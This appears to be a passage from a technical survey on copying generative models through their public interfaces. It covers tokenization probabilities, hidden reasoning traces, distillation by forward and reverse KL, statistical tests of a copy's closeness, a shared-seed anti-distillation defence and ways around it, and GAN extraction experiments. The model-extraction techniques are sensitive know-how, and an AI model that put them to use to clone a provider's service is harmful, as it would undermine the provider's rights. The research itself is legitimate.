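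In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), Geh, Zhang and colleagues counted more than 10²⁶⁷ ways to tokenize their abstract with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. They proved that computing the sum of the tokenizations' probabilities is #P-hard and that even finding its largest term is NP-hard. Both proofs turn a logical formula into a string. In the proof for the largest term, the string begins with "abc" repeated once for each variable in the formula. The vocabulary allows each "abc" to be split only as a + bc, which stands for "true", or as ab + c, which stands for "false". A row of d's follows, one for each clause. The model gives a d a probability of 0.9 if the earlier tokens make its clause true, and 0.1 otherwise. The most probable tokenizations are then the ones that satisfy the whole formula. The proof for the sum relates the total to the number of satisfying assignments,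 as with the OR gates.

This is another worst case, with a model built for the purpose. For ordinary text, the canonical sequence usually has nearly all the probability. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum for two models by importance sampling, which draws tokenizations at random and weights them to correct for how they were drawn. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 needed 1.1076 bits per character with the canonical tokenization and 1.1026 with the estimated sum, a difference of 0.45%. The difference was usually below 0.5%, but reached 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2% on transcribed speeches. Long, rare words seem to contribute to the difference.

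A difference of 0.45% in bits can still be a large factor in probability. The test passages had 800 tokens, or about 3,200 characters at four characters per token. Over that length, 0.005 bits per character adds up to 16 bits, so the true probability of a passage is about 65,000 times its canonical score. The log-likelihood hardly changes because 16 bits is a small fraction of the roughly 3,500 bits for the whole passage.

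For a few words, the canonical score is far too low. Geh and colleagues found that the canonical tokenization of "Hypnopaturist", Hyp + nop + atu + rist, had 0.04% of the word's total probability, while Hyp + no + patu + rist had 99.48%.

Studies disagree about the total probability of noncanonical sequences. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that the canonical scores of all possible texts can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the model generates a noncanonical sequence. When they restricted Llama 3.1 8B to canonical sequences and rescaled the probabilities, the average score improved by 1.4 bits per string. This implies that about 38% (2⁻¹·⁴) of the strings the model generates without a prompt are canonical from beginning to end. The figure is rough because their test for canonical sequences makes occasional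 mistakes.

A small risk at each token adds up over a long text, which helps reconcile this figure with the results on Wikipedia. The kind of text matters too. Geh and colleagues found that most of the noncanonical sequences their models generated were not English, and many were code or used non-Latin characters.

### Probabilities for bytes

A target and its copy are also hard to compare if they use different tokenizers, because their token probabilities are not directly comparable (*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). One solution is to compute probabilities for bytes, the units in which computers store text.

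Simply cutting the text at a given byte doesn't work. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the small language model OLMo 2 1B the unfinished phrase "Hello wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because " world" is always a single token in its training data. After "Hello" alone, it assigned " world" a probability of 0.03.

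Their method, ByteSampler, adds up the probabilities of all the canonical token sequences that cover the text so far. Only the last token may extend beyond it. For "Hello wor", these sequences include "Hello" + " world" and "Hello" + " work", and grouping them by the letter that follows "Hello wor" gives the probabilities of "l", "k" and so on. The sum has few terms because, with byte-pair encoding, only the last few bytes could be split into tokens in more than one way. For extracts of 100 characters, ordinary scoring processed 23.5 tokens on average, and ByteSampler processed 0.72 more. An earlier exact method that also included noncanonical sequences would have needed to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens.

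ByteSampler leaves out the noncanonical sequences that make the full sum hard to compute, so it is consistent with the hardness proof. These sequences have very little probability at each step. When Hayase and colleagues blocked noncanonical tokens, the loss of OLMo 2 7B changed by 0.0002 nats per byte.

In *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025) convert probabilities directly from one tokenizer to another. If the new vocabulary is the old one without its most recent merges, the exact conversion takes a constant number of model evaluations per token. The exact algorithm is slow for unrelated vocabularies, so they also offer an approximation that keeps only the most promising tokenizations. They too assume that the model never generates noncanonical sequences.

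These methods need the probabilities of many tokens that the model did not draw. Someone with the weights can compute them, but a service that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it drew doesn't provide enough information.

### Hidden reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a service may hide this trace from the user. The trace is then a latent variable. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the probability of an answer as

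p(answer | question) = Σ p(trace | question) · p(answer | question, trace), summed over all traces.

Suppose a model has only two possible traces for a question. It writes the first with probability 0.7 and then gives a particular answer with probability 0.9. It writes the second with probability 0.3 and then gives the same answer with probability 0.2. The answer's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. But the model computes the answer's token probabilities after writing a trace, so the score shown beside the answer may be 0.9.

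Repeating the question and averaging the displayed scores does not correct this. Of every 69 runs that end in this answer, 63 used the first trace, so the displayed scores average about 0.84.

Real models have far too many possible reasoning traces to sum over. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) calls the sum intractable even for a model that reasons in short sequences of special tokens. Turning the reasoning off doesn't help, because the model may then give the answer a different probability.

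Sampling works well for short answers. A customer can ask the same question 100 times and count how often the answer appears, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 in this example without using log-probabilities. The owner can reduce the error to about 0.03 by averaging p(answer | question, trace) over 100 traces. For a page of text, counting is useless because the same page will almost never appear twice. The owner's average could also be unreliable, since it may depend on rare traces that lead to almost exactly that wording.

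### Pictures and sound from a decoder

An autoregressive image model usually works with a compressed version of the picture. An encoder network turns the picture into a grid of vectors and replaces each one with the number of the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a fixed list of vectors. The model learns to generate sequences of these numbers, and a decoder network turns them into pixels. The model's exact likelihood is therefore the probability of the number sequence, not of the finished picture. Audio models that generate codec tokens work the same way, with a waveform in place of the pixels.

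Suppose the decoder makes each picture from 256 tokens, using a codebook of 16,384 entries. It can then produce at most 2³⁵⁸⁴ different pictures, out of about 2¹⁵⁷²⁸⁶⁴ possible colour images of 256 × 256 pixels. A real photograph is almost certainly not among them, so its probability under the model is zero, even if the decoder can produce a picture that looks the same. A picture that the model generated has a code, but someone who has only the picture must find that code.

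Running a generated image back through the encoder recovers only some of its original tokens. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) decoded 1,000 generated token sequences into images and encoded them again. On average, 66% of the tokens matched the originals. The match fell to 31% after strong JPEG compression and to 1% after cropping. When they decoded and re-encoded text from Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% of the tokens matched.

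Developers train the encoder and decoder to reproduce a photograph after encoding and decoding it, but not to recover the original tokens from a generated picture. The encoder therefore finds tokens that would produce a similar picture, and the model may give these a very different probability from the original ones. Jovanović and colleagues made the recovered tokens match the originals more closely by retraining the decoder and a copy of the encoder, which only the owner of a service can do. The owner can more simply record the tokens when generating the picture.

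Other image models, such as STARFlow and many diffusion models, generate continuous latents. The decoded pictures usually lie on a thin surface among all possible images, as a GAN's do, so they have no usable pixel density. The density of the latents depends on their scale, just as the density of pixels depends on the scale of pixel values. Each developer can choose a different scale, so densities from models with different autoencoders are not comparable.

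### Sampling settings, guidance and filters

A service can also change the model's probabilities before it samples. A *temperature* of T raises each token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Top-p* truncation keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough of them to reach a total probability of p. For three tokens, the effects are:

| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
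|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The owner can calculate the adjusted probabilities without running the model again. But if the service samples at temperature 0.5 and returns the raw log-probabilities, a copier who uses them to estimate the target's entropy gets 0.99 bits per token instead of 0.86. The estimated forward KL of a perfect copy would then be −0.13 bits per token, although a true KL divergence can't be negative.

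Image services often use *classifier-free guidance*, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) gives the guided score, the direction that the sampler follows, as

ω · ∇log p_t(y | prompt) + (1 − ω) · ∇log p_t(y),

where ω is the guidance strength. A strength of 1 means no guidance, and higher values match the prompt more closely but often reduce variety. The effect can be large. For DiT-XL/2, a Transformer-based diffusion model, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a strength of 1.5 improved the FID from 9.62 to 2.27.

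The formula suggests that guidance samples from a "tilted" distribution proportional to p(x | prompt)^ω · p(x)^(1−ω). Suppose picture A has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and picture B has 0.4 and 0.7. With ω = 2, the weights are 0.6²/0.3 = 1.2 and 0.4²/0.7 = 0.23, so the tilted distribution gives A a probability of 84%.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that guided models do not sample from this tilted distribution. At each step, the sampler tilts the two noisy distributions, which gives a different result from adding noise to the tilted distribution. The paper cites a 2024 proof by Bradley and Nakkiran that two standard samplers, DDPM (with random steps) and DDIM (without), produce different distributions under guidance, and that neither is the tilted one. The raw densities with and without the prompt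 are therefore not enough to compute a guided output's probability. For DDIM, the owner could integrate the divergence of the guided velocity, which takes about twice as many network evaluations as for an unguided model.

Some services rewrite the prompt before passing it to the model. If the rewriting is random, the probability of a picture is a sum over all possible rewrites, just as an answer's probability is a sum over traces. The effect of a filter is easier to calculate. If a filter rejects 20% of the outputs for a prompt and the service draws again until one passes, every output that the filter accepts becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable.

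Whether a deployed system is an evaluator thus depends on everything between the prompt and the finished output. Someone who runs an open-weight language model at temperature 1, without a reasoning trace, can compute the probability of its text almost exactly. If a company adds a hidden reasoning trace and a prompt rewriter to the same model, even the company may only be able to estimate the probability of an answer, although both systems are autoregressive.

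### When one path is enough

The probability of a single path is good enough for many purposes. It is a lower bound on the total, since including other paths can only increase the sum. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) raise this bound by scoring more tokenizations, each once. They start with those that split one canonical token in two, because these have a large share of the remaining probability. Importance sampling with the same number of samples does not guarantee a lower bound, and it gave a lower estimate than their method more than half the time for every model and dataset they tested.

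The canonical score alone is also usually enough for choosing between answers. On a set of science questions, Gemma 3 27B chose correctly 93.4% of the time by canonical score and 81.1% by the estimated total of the noncanonical tokenizations. Geh and colleagues gained one or two percentage points on average by estimating the full sum, but only with a carefully chosen number of samples. The gain appeared before the estimates had converged, so it isn't evidence that using the true sum would improve accuracy.

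A lower bound has to include the probability of the path. In the example with two traces, 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 is a valid lower bound on 0.69, but the displayed score of 0.9 is not. For real reasoning, even the valid bound is useless, because a 2,000-token trace at half a bit per token has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, while the yes-or-no answer may have a probability of 0.69. Unlike any single reasoning trace, the canonical token sequence usually has most of the probability, so one path is enough for tokenization.

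Even for plain text, the missing paths can matter when a copier subtracts one score from another. An error of 16 bits is negligible for a passage that takes 3,500 bits, but not if the forward KL between target and copy is only 20 bits.

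## Learning a copy from samples alone, and from samples with probabilities

Someone who copies a model through its public interface always gets outputs and sometimes gets their probabilities too. Outputs alone are enough to train a copy. Probabilities make the training more efficient, and they help even more with checking the copy.

### Training on samples alone

Maximum-likelihood training needs no probabilities from the target. The copy's average negative log-likelihood on the target's outputs is the forward KL plus the target's entropy, and training the copy does not change that entropy. Any change to the copy that lowers this average therefore lowers the forward KL by the same amount, whatever kind of model the target is.

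Suppose a target answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. An untrained copy that gives each answer a probability of 50% has an average negative log-likelihood of 1 bit. After some training, the copy gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and the average falls to 0.759 bits. The copier knows that the forward KL has fallen by 0.241 bits, but needs the target's entropy, 0.722 bits, to find out that 0.037 bits remain. The copier could estimate the entropy here by counting answers, but counting does not work for pictures or pages of text.

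Rare outputs are hard to learn from samples alone. If an output has a probability of one in a million, a copier who collects a million outputs has a 37% chance of never seeing it. It takes about 3 million outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 100 million to estimate its probability with a standard error of 10%. The training loss is also insensitive to errors on such an output. If the copy gives it a thousandth of the correct probability, the forward KL rises by less than 0.00001 bits. A service that returned the probability of any given output would provide the correct value in one query.

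Samples are more useful if the copier can choose which outputs they are drawn from. In the *conditional sampling* model, the copier names a set of outputs and receives a random draw from within that set. *Optimal mass estimation in the conditional sampling model* (2025) gives a method for estimating the probability of a single output from such draws. The number of draws grows only as log log N for N possible outputs, plus a term that depends on the accuracy required.

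Some text services allow a limited version of this by letting the customer write the beginning of the reply. Suppose a reply has six tokens, each with a probability of 1/10 given the ones before it, so the whole reply has a probability of one in a million. The copier can estimate each of the six probabilities separately from about 5,400 single-token draws. This takes 32,400 draws in total, compared with 100 million draws of whole replies for the same standard error of 10%. The method doesn't work with a service that returns only finished pictures.

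### What a probability adds to each sample

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much faster a copy can learn if each answer comes with probabilities. Their setting has S possible prompts and A possible answers, and the copier collects n answers. They measured the error by the *total variation distance*, averaged over prompts. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers.

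The table gives their results. The example assumes 100 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and 10 million collected answers, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| What comes with each answer | Error in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √(SA/n) | 0.1 |
| The probability of that answer | SA/n | 0.01 |
| The probabilities of all possible answers | S/n | 0.00001 |

If the service returns only answers, the copier has to estimate their probabilities from counts, and halving the error takes four times as many answers. If each answer comes with its probability, the copier knows that probability exactly after seeing the answer once, and only the probabilities of unseen answers remain uncertain. If the service returns the whole distribution, the copier needs only one query per prompt.

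If the copier weights each answer's term in the usual loss by the target's probability for that answer, it counts the probabilities twice, because probable answers already appear more often in the data. Zhao and Zhu prove that the copy then converges to the squares of the target's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. If the target's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the copy learns 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, as if the service had sampled at a temperature of 0.5. A loss based on the squared differences between log-probabilities avoids this bias.

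For a language model, each "prompt" in this theory is the text so far, and each "answer" is the next token. The theory treats every prompt separately, so the copy learns nothing about one prompt from the answers to another. Neural networks do generalize across prompts. Without this, they could not learn from any realistic amount of text. The rates therefore show how much information each kind of reply contains but do not predict how many replies a real copier needs.

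### Reverse KL and Parallel WaveNet

Reverse KL training tests the copy on its own outputs. With P for the target's distribution and Q for the copy's,

KL(Q‖P) = average of log Q(x) − log P(x) over the copy's outputs x.

This requires the target's log-probability for outputs the copy produced, many of which the target may never have produced. A service that returns probabilities only with its own outputs is not enough.

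A well-known early example comes from speech synthesis. DeepMind's WaveNet was an autoregressive model that generated sound waves directly, one value at a time. Each second of speech required 24,000 values, and WaveNet produced 172 per second on one graphics processor, so a second of speech took more than two minutes to generate. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a faster model, the student, to imitate it.

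The student was an inverse autoregressive flow, which generates outputs and scores them quickly but is slow to score any other data. Training it by maximum likelihood on recordings would therefore have been impractical. Reverse KL avoids this because the student only has to score its own outputs, and WaveNet can score them in one parallel pass.

In each training step, the student turns noise into a short clip of sound. WaveNet then computes its distribution for each value in the clip, given the values before it. The loss is

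KL(Q‖P) = (average of −log P(x) over the student's clips) − (entropy of Q).

The student's entropy is easy to compute because the student draws each value from a logistic distribution, a bell curve similar to the normal distribution. A logistic distribution with scale s has an entropy of ln s + 2 nats, and the student's total entropy is the sum of these entropies over all the values in the clip.

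Without the entropy term, the student would learn to produce only the clip to which WaveNet assigns the highest probability, which is not a typical clip. Van den Oord and colleagues give the example of white noise, where every value comes from a standard normal distribution. The most probable value is zero, so the most probable clip is silence, although white noise is a loud hiss. When they looked for the most probable speech, the result was almost silent.

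Even the full reverse KL did not produce natural speech. A student trained on it could still produce quiet or whispering voices, so van den Oord and colleagues added further losses. One compared the energy in different frequency bands with that in recordings of human speech, another penalized bad pronunciation, and a third penalized sounds to which WaveNet assigned high probability whatever the text. *FloWaveNet* (2018) likewise reports that a student trained on the reverse KL alone collapses to one mode of WaveNet's distribution, which is the usual weakness of reverse KL.

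The student produced over 500,000 values per second, more than 20 times as fast as real time. Listeners rated both the student and WaveNet 4.41 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.19 for an older system that joined recorded fragments of speech. Google used the student in Google Assistant. Models with equal ratings can still have different distributions, and the additional losses trained the student to resemble human recordings as well as WaveNet.

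Van den Oord and colleagues also needed WaveNet's weights, not just its probabilities. They used the weights to compute the gradient of log P(x) with respect to the sound wave, which gives the student a direction in which to change each value. A copier who could get only log P(x) for any chosen output could use reinforcement learning instead, with log P(x) − log Q(x) as the reward. This minimizes the same reverse KL, but training is much noisier because each output provides one number instead of a direction for every value.

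Flows could soon be trained without a teacher. According to *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis* (2020), FloWaveNet and a similar model, WaveGlow, are flows trained directly on recordings, using layers that are fast to compute in both directions. Someone copying a speech service could train such a flow on the service's audio without access to the service's probabilities.

### Distilling diffusion models

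Reverse KL is also the basis of a popular way to turn a slow diffusion model into a one-step generator. In 2023, Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2023), in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation*, used it although neither model's density was practical to compute. Training only needs the gradient of the reverse KL, which is

average of (s_Q(x) − s_P(x)) · ∂x/∂θ over the generator's images x.

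Here θ stands for the generator's weights. The scores s_P and s_Q, as in diffusion models, are the gradients of log P(x) and log Q(x) with respect to the image x.

Suppose the target's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the copy's follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1. Then s_P(x) = −x and s_Q(x) = −(x − 2), so the difference is 2 for every x. Gradient descent therefore lowers the copy's mean until it reaches 0, where the difference is 0.

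For images, a fixed copy of the original diffusion model supplies s_P. A second diffusion network, which keeps training on the generator's latest images, supplies s_Q. Yin and colleagues add noise to the images before computing either score because the two sets of clean images might not overlap. Scores also contain little information about how common each cluster of images is, so the generator can neglect some clusters. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues also train the generator on pairs of a noise vector and the image that the original model makes from it.

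The resulting generator took 90 milliseconds per picture, compared with 2,590 for Stable Diffusion, and had an FID of 2.62 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. Newer work such as *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) still uses the difference between two scores. *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025) notes that diffusion distillation typically relies on the teacher's score estimates, or on its predictions of the clean image. A public interface that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide either of these, the teacher's weights, from which Yin and colleagues started their generator, or the noise from which each picture was generated.

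A copier without the target's network can still get a fast copy in two ways. *DiffRatio* (2025) trains a one-step generator without a teacher, using a single small network to estimate the difference between the scores directly, and a copier could try the same method with the target's pictures as training data. It could also train an ordinary multi-step diffusion model on those pictures and then distil that model, whose weights it owns. Both methods take more samples and computation than starting from the target's own network.

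### Checking a copy

Computer scientists have studied how much easier it is to compare two distributions if one can look up probabilities. Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, defined the *dual-access* model, in which one oracle returns a random output of the distribution and another returns the probability of any output one asks about. In the weaker model of Onak and Sun (2018), in *Probability–Revealing Samples*, each random output arrives with its probability, but one cannot ask about other outputs.

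A copier with dual access can learn the probability of the one-in-a-million output with one query, but a copier with only probability-revealing samples needs a million draws on average to see that output and learn its probability.

A text service that returns log-probabilities for any text the customer submits gives dual access. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services return log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but not for text the customer chooses. This kind of access is closer to probability-revealing samples.

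For measuring the total variation distance, the weaker model is enough. The distance equals half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all outputs. Since both distributions add up to 1, the total excess where P is larger equals the total shortfall where P is smaller, so one can leave out the factor of one half and count only the excess:

TV(P, Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)), summed over the x with P(x) > Q(x).

Taking P(x) out as a factor gives

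TV(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) = the average of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x)) over the target's outputs.

In the example of the two OR gates, the target outputs (1,1) with probability 5/8 and each other pair with probability 1/8. A copy that has learned the two bits separately and treats them as independent gives (1,1) a probability of 9/16, (0,0) a probability of 1/16, and the other pairs 3/16 each. The formula gives 0.1 when the target outputs (1,1), 0.5 when it outputs (0,0), and 0 otherwise. The average over the target's outputs is 5/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.125. This is also the difference between how often the two models output a pair of equal bits, which is 75% for the target and 62.5% for the copy.

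Each term of the average lies between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of an error of γ or more with m independent outputs is at most 2·exp(−2γ²m). For example, 738 outputs are enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on the size of the outputs, so it is the same for 10-bit strings and million-pixel images.

This assumes that the copier knows both P(x) and Q(x) for each finished output, although Canonne and Rubinfeld show that small relative errors do little harm. So the copy must be an evaluator, and the service must return the probabilities it actually samples with. A hidden reasoning trace or an image decoder would violate this assumption.

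Samples alone can be almost useless for the same task. Suppose the copy outputs all 100-bit strings with equal probability, while the target uses only half of them, chosen at random. The total variation distance is 1/2, but a thousand outputs from either model look like random strings with no repetitions. The target tends to repeat sooner, but repetitions only become likely after about 10¹⁵ outputs. If the outputs come with probabilities, one output from the target is enough, because P(x) is twice Q(x) and the formula gives 1/2.

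*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) cites a general result that, with samples alone, telling whether two distributions over n-bit outputs are equal or far apart takes on the order of 2^(2n/3) samples in the worst case. Estimating the distance between them is even harder. The table applies this result and the limits collected by Canonne and Rubinfeld to 100-bit outputs, leaving out constants except in the last row.

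| What the copier has | Question | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of both models | Equal or far apart? | 10²⁰ |
| Outputs of the target, probabilities from the copy | Equal or far apart? | 10¹⁵ |
| Outputs of the target, probabilities from the copy | How far apart? | 10²⁸ |
| Outputs of the target, probabilities from both | How far apart, to within 0.05? | 738 |

The first three rows are worst-case results, with no assumptions about the structure of the distributions. Real copies often differ from their targets in ways that a classifier can learn to recognize. If a classifier correctly sorts 80% of new outputs from an equal mixture of the two models, the total variation distance between them must be at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, apart from sampling error. Samples can therefore show that a copy is bad, but in general they can't show that it is close, because the distance may be large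 even when the classifier fails, as it can be between a pseudorandom generator's outputs and truly random strings.

Even with probabilities, the total variation distance is not very informative for long outputs. A copy with a forward KL of 0.01 nats per token has a forward KL of 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The total variation distance over whole passages would then typically be about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, although each next-token prediction is nearly right. The forward KL per token is more informative for long texts, but it has no guarantee like the one for 738 samples, because a single output to which the copy gives an extremely low probability can dominate the average.

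Log-probabilities also make it easy to notice that a target has changed, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues showed in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Their test sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These log-probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the target has not changed, partly because servers process requests in varying groups, so the test compares averages over several requests.

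The test detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted some of a model's weights, it reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, while a test based on the text of the replies reliably detected the change only when half of the weights were gone. Running the test every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the text-based test. Someone copying a model could use it to check that the target hasn't changed while they collect data. But it works only if the service returns log-probabilities. Of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, 23% did.

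### Making samples from many accounts less useful

These sample counts all assume that the samples are independent. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposed a defence that breaks this assumption for copiers who use many accounts. Copiers use many accounts because a single account that sends a huge number of requests is easy to detect.

The defence changes only the random numbers behind each output. In the simplest version, for a model without prompts, the first request from every account uses the same secret random seed, the second request from every account uses another, and so on. Each account still receives independent outputs with the correct distribution, so a customer with one account notices no difference. But a copier who sends T requests from each of K accounts receives only T different outputs, each K times.

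Diao and colleagues calculated the effect on the generalization gap, which is the difference between the copy's average loss on the collected outputs and on new ones. Their bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√(KT) with independent samples, but only as 1/√T with shared seeds. For 50 accounts, sharing seeds therefore makes the bound about seven times as large. These are upper bounds, but Diao and colleagues cite earlier results showing that bounds of this kind are tight up to constant factors.

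If the model takes prompts, the service sorts them into buckets of similar meaning. The seed then depends on the bucket and how many times the account has used it. For example, two accounts get the same seed when each asks its third question about the same kind of algebra problem. The bound is now a term that shrinks as 1/√(NT), where N is the number of buckets the copier's prompts fall into, plus terms for the differences between prompts in the same bucket and for random variation in how often each bucket comes up. It therefore predicts substantial harm only if N is much smaller than the number of accounts.

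To test the defence on images, Diao and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on a million pictures generated by a larger one and collected through 50 simulated accounts. They simultaneously varied how much of the noise the accounts shared and how often the service assigned a request to the correct bucket. The table shows results for two target models, with 777 million and 125 million parameters. A lower FID means a better copy.

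| Shared noise and correct buckets | Larger target: copy's FID to target | Larger target: copy's FID to real photographs | Smaller target: copy's FID to target | Smaller target: copy's FID to real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 4.53 | 8.50 | 2.80 | 9.39 |
| 70% | 5.20 | 9.20 | 3.13 | 9.75 |
| 90% | 16.32 | 21.09 | 13.61 | 22.67 |
| 100% | 26.95 | 29.8 | 29.76 | 25.94 |

The defence was very effective at 90% and above but made little difference at 70%. Since both settings changed together, the experiment does not show which mattered more. With complete sharing, the copy of the larger model had a loss of 0.130 on its training pictures and 0.848 on new ones, so it had largely memorized the few distinct pictures it received.

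For text, the target was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight language model. It answered mathematics and programming questions, each worded in ten ways. Prompts in the same bucket shared a seed 70% of the time. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each copy solved.

| Test | Copy | Before training | Independent samples | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
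| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The copies still made 56% to 81% of the progress they made with independent samples. Such a defence would slow someone copying a language model, but would not prevent useful copying.

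A copier who knows about the defence may also be able to avoid it. Seeds repeat across accounts but never within one account, so the copier could send all ten wordings of a question from the same account and receive ten independent answers. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that copiers could group similar prompts like this, or reword them so that they fall into different buckets. They think it is difficult to work out where the buckets begin and end, but they do not claim that this guarantees security. The defence is also weaker against someone copying a model's general abilities, because the prompts then fall into many buckets. It would also affect researchers who legitimately use many accounts to evaluate a model, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access without shared seeds.

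The shared seeds affect which outputs the service draws, but not the probabilities it computes. If the service also returned log-probabilities, repeating a prompt would still reveal little new, but each different prompt would provide information about the tokens the service did not draw. A copier could still measure the total variation distance with 738 samples, provided they all came from one account.

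## Copying image, video and audio generators

A service that sells generated images, video or audio normally returns only the finished file, so anyone copying the generator has to train on its outputs alone. Published experiments show that this can work well for images, but also that a copier who collects only a few outputs, or trains on them in the wrong way, can end up with a worse model than the one they started from.

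### Copying one GAN with another

Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, made the first systematic study of copying GANs. They use *accuracy* for the FID between the copy's pictures and the target's, and *fidelity* for the FID between the copy's pictures and the target's training photographs. Lower is better for both. The names are confusing because, for classifiers, a high-fidelity copy repeats the target's predictions, including its mistakes. "Distance from the target" and "distance from the photographs" are clearer.

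The distance that matters depends on the copier's aim. Someone who wants to offer the same pictures as a competitor needs a copy that is close to the target, while someone who wants the benefit of the competitor's photograph collection needs one that is close to the photographs.

Hu and Pang used two GAN designs, Progressive GAN and SNGAN, which differ in their loss functions and training procedures. They trained each design on about 200,000 photographs of faces and, separately, on about 126,000 photographs of churches, all reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. They collected 50,000 pictures from each of these four target models and used each set to train two new GANs, one of each design. The table gives the FIDs.

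| Target | Copy | Faces: distance from target | Faces: distance from photographs | Churches: distance from target | Churches: distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | none (the target itself) | 0 | 3.40 | 0 | 5.88 |
| Progressive GAN | Progressive GAN | 1.02 | 4.93 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| Progressive GAN | SNGAN | 4.49 | 9.29 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| SNGAN | none (the target itself) | 0 | 7.60 | 0 | 12.72 |
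| SNGAN | Progressive GAN | 1.39 | 9.57 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| SNGAN | SNGAN | 5.34 | 17.32 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

The best copy had an FID of only 1.02 from its target. The FID compares just the means and covariances of image features, so a low value doesn't prove that the two distributions are the same. Hu and Pang could not calculate the forward KL as a check, because neither GAN can compute the probability of an image.

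The copier could have a different design from the target. Progressive GAN, the stronger of the two models, copied SNGAN much better than another SNGAN did.

In this experiment, the copier could choose the noise vectors that the target turned into pictures. The distribution of these vectors made little difference. The best copy's distance from the target was 0.98 with uniform noise and 1.02 with the normal noise used in the target's training.

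### Why more queries do not close the gap

Every copy was further from the photographs than its target was. The best copy had a distance of 4.93, while its target had 3.40. With 90,000 pictures instead of 50,000, the copy's distance fell only to 4.44.

More pictures from the target bring the copy closer to the target, but not to the photographs. A perfect copy would be as far from the photographs as the target is, at a distance of 3.40, because it would reproduce all the target's errors. The copier cannot correct these errors because the pictures don't show which of their features are mistakes.

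The copies also exaggerated the targets' errors. The FID is a squared distance, so if a copy's deviations from its target were unrelated to the target's own errors, the copy's FID from the real data would roughly equal the target's FID from the real data plus the copy's FID from the target. For the best copy, that sum is 3.40 + 1.02 = 4.42, but the measured FID was 4.93. The measured value exceeds the sum for seven of the eight copies, which suggests that copies tend to err in the same direction as their targets.

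Hu and Pang found a likely reason when they sorted pictures into 30 groups of similar images. Progressive GAN produced the common groups more often than they occurred among the photographs, and the rare groups less often. Its copies exaggerated both differences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the shares of the 30 groups was 0.0041 between the target and the photographs, and 0.0091 between its Progressive GAN copy and the photographs, although it was only 0.0018 between the copy and the target.

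Real photographs can correct some of these errors. When one SNGAN copied another's faces, its distance from the photographs was 17.32. Adding 10% of the target's training photographs reduced this to 11.04, and adding 30% reduced it to 7.89, close to the target's 7.60. But 30% is about 60,000 photographs, more than the 50,000 pictures from the target, so the copier is then largely training an ordinary GAN on real data.

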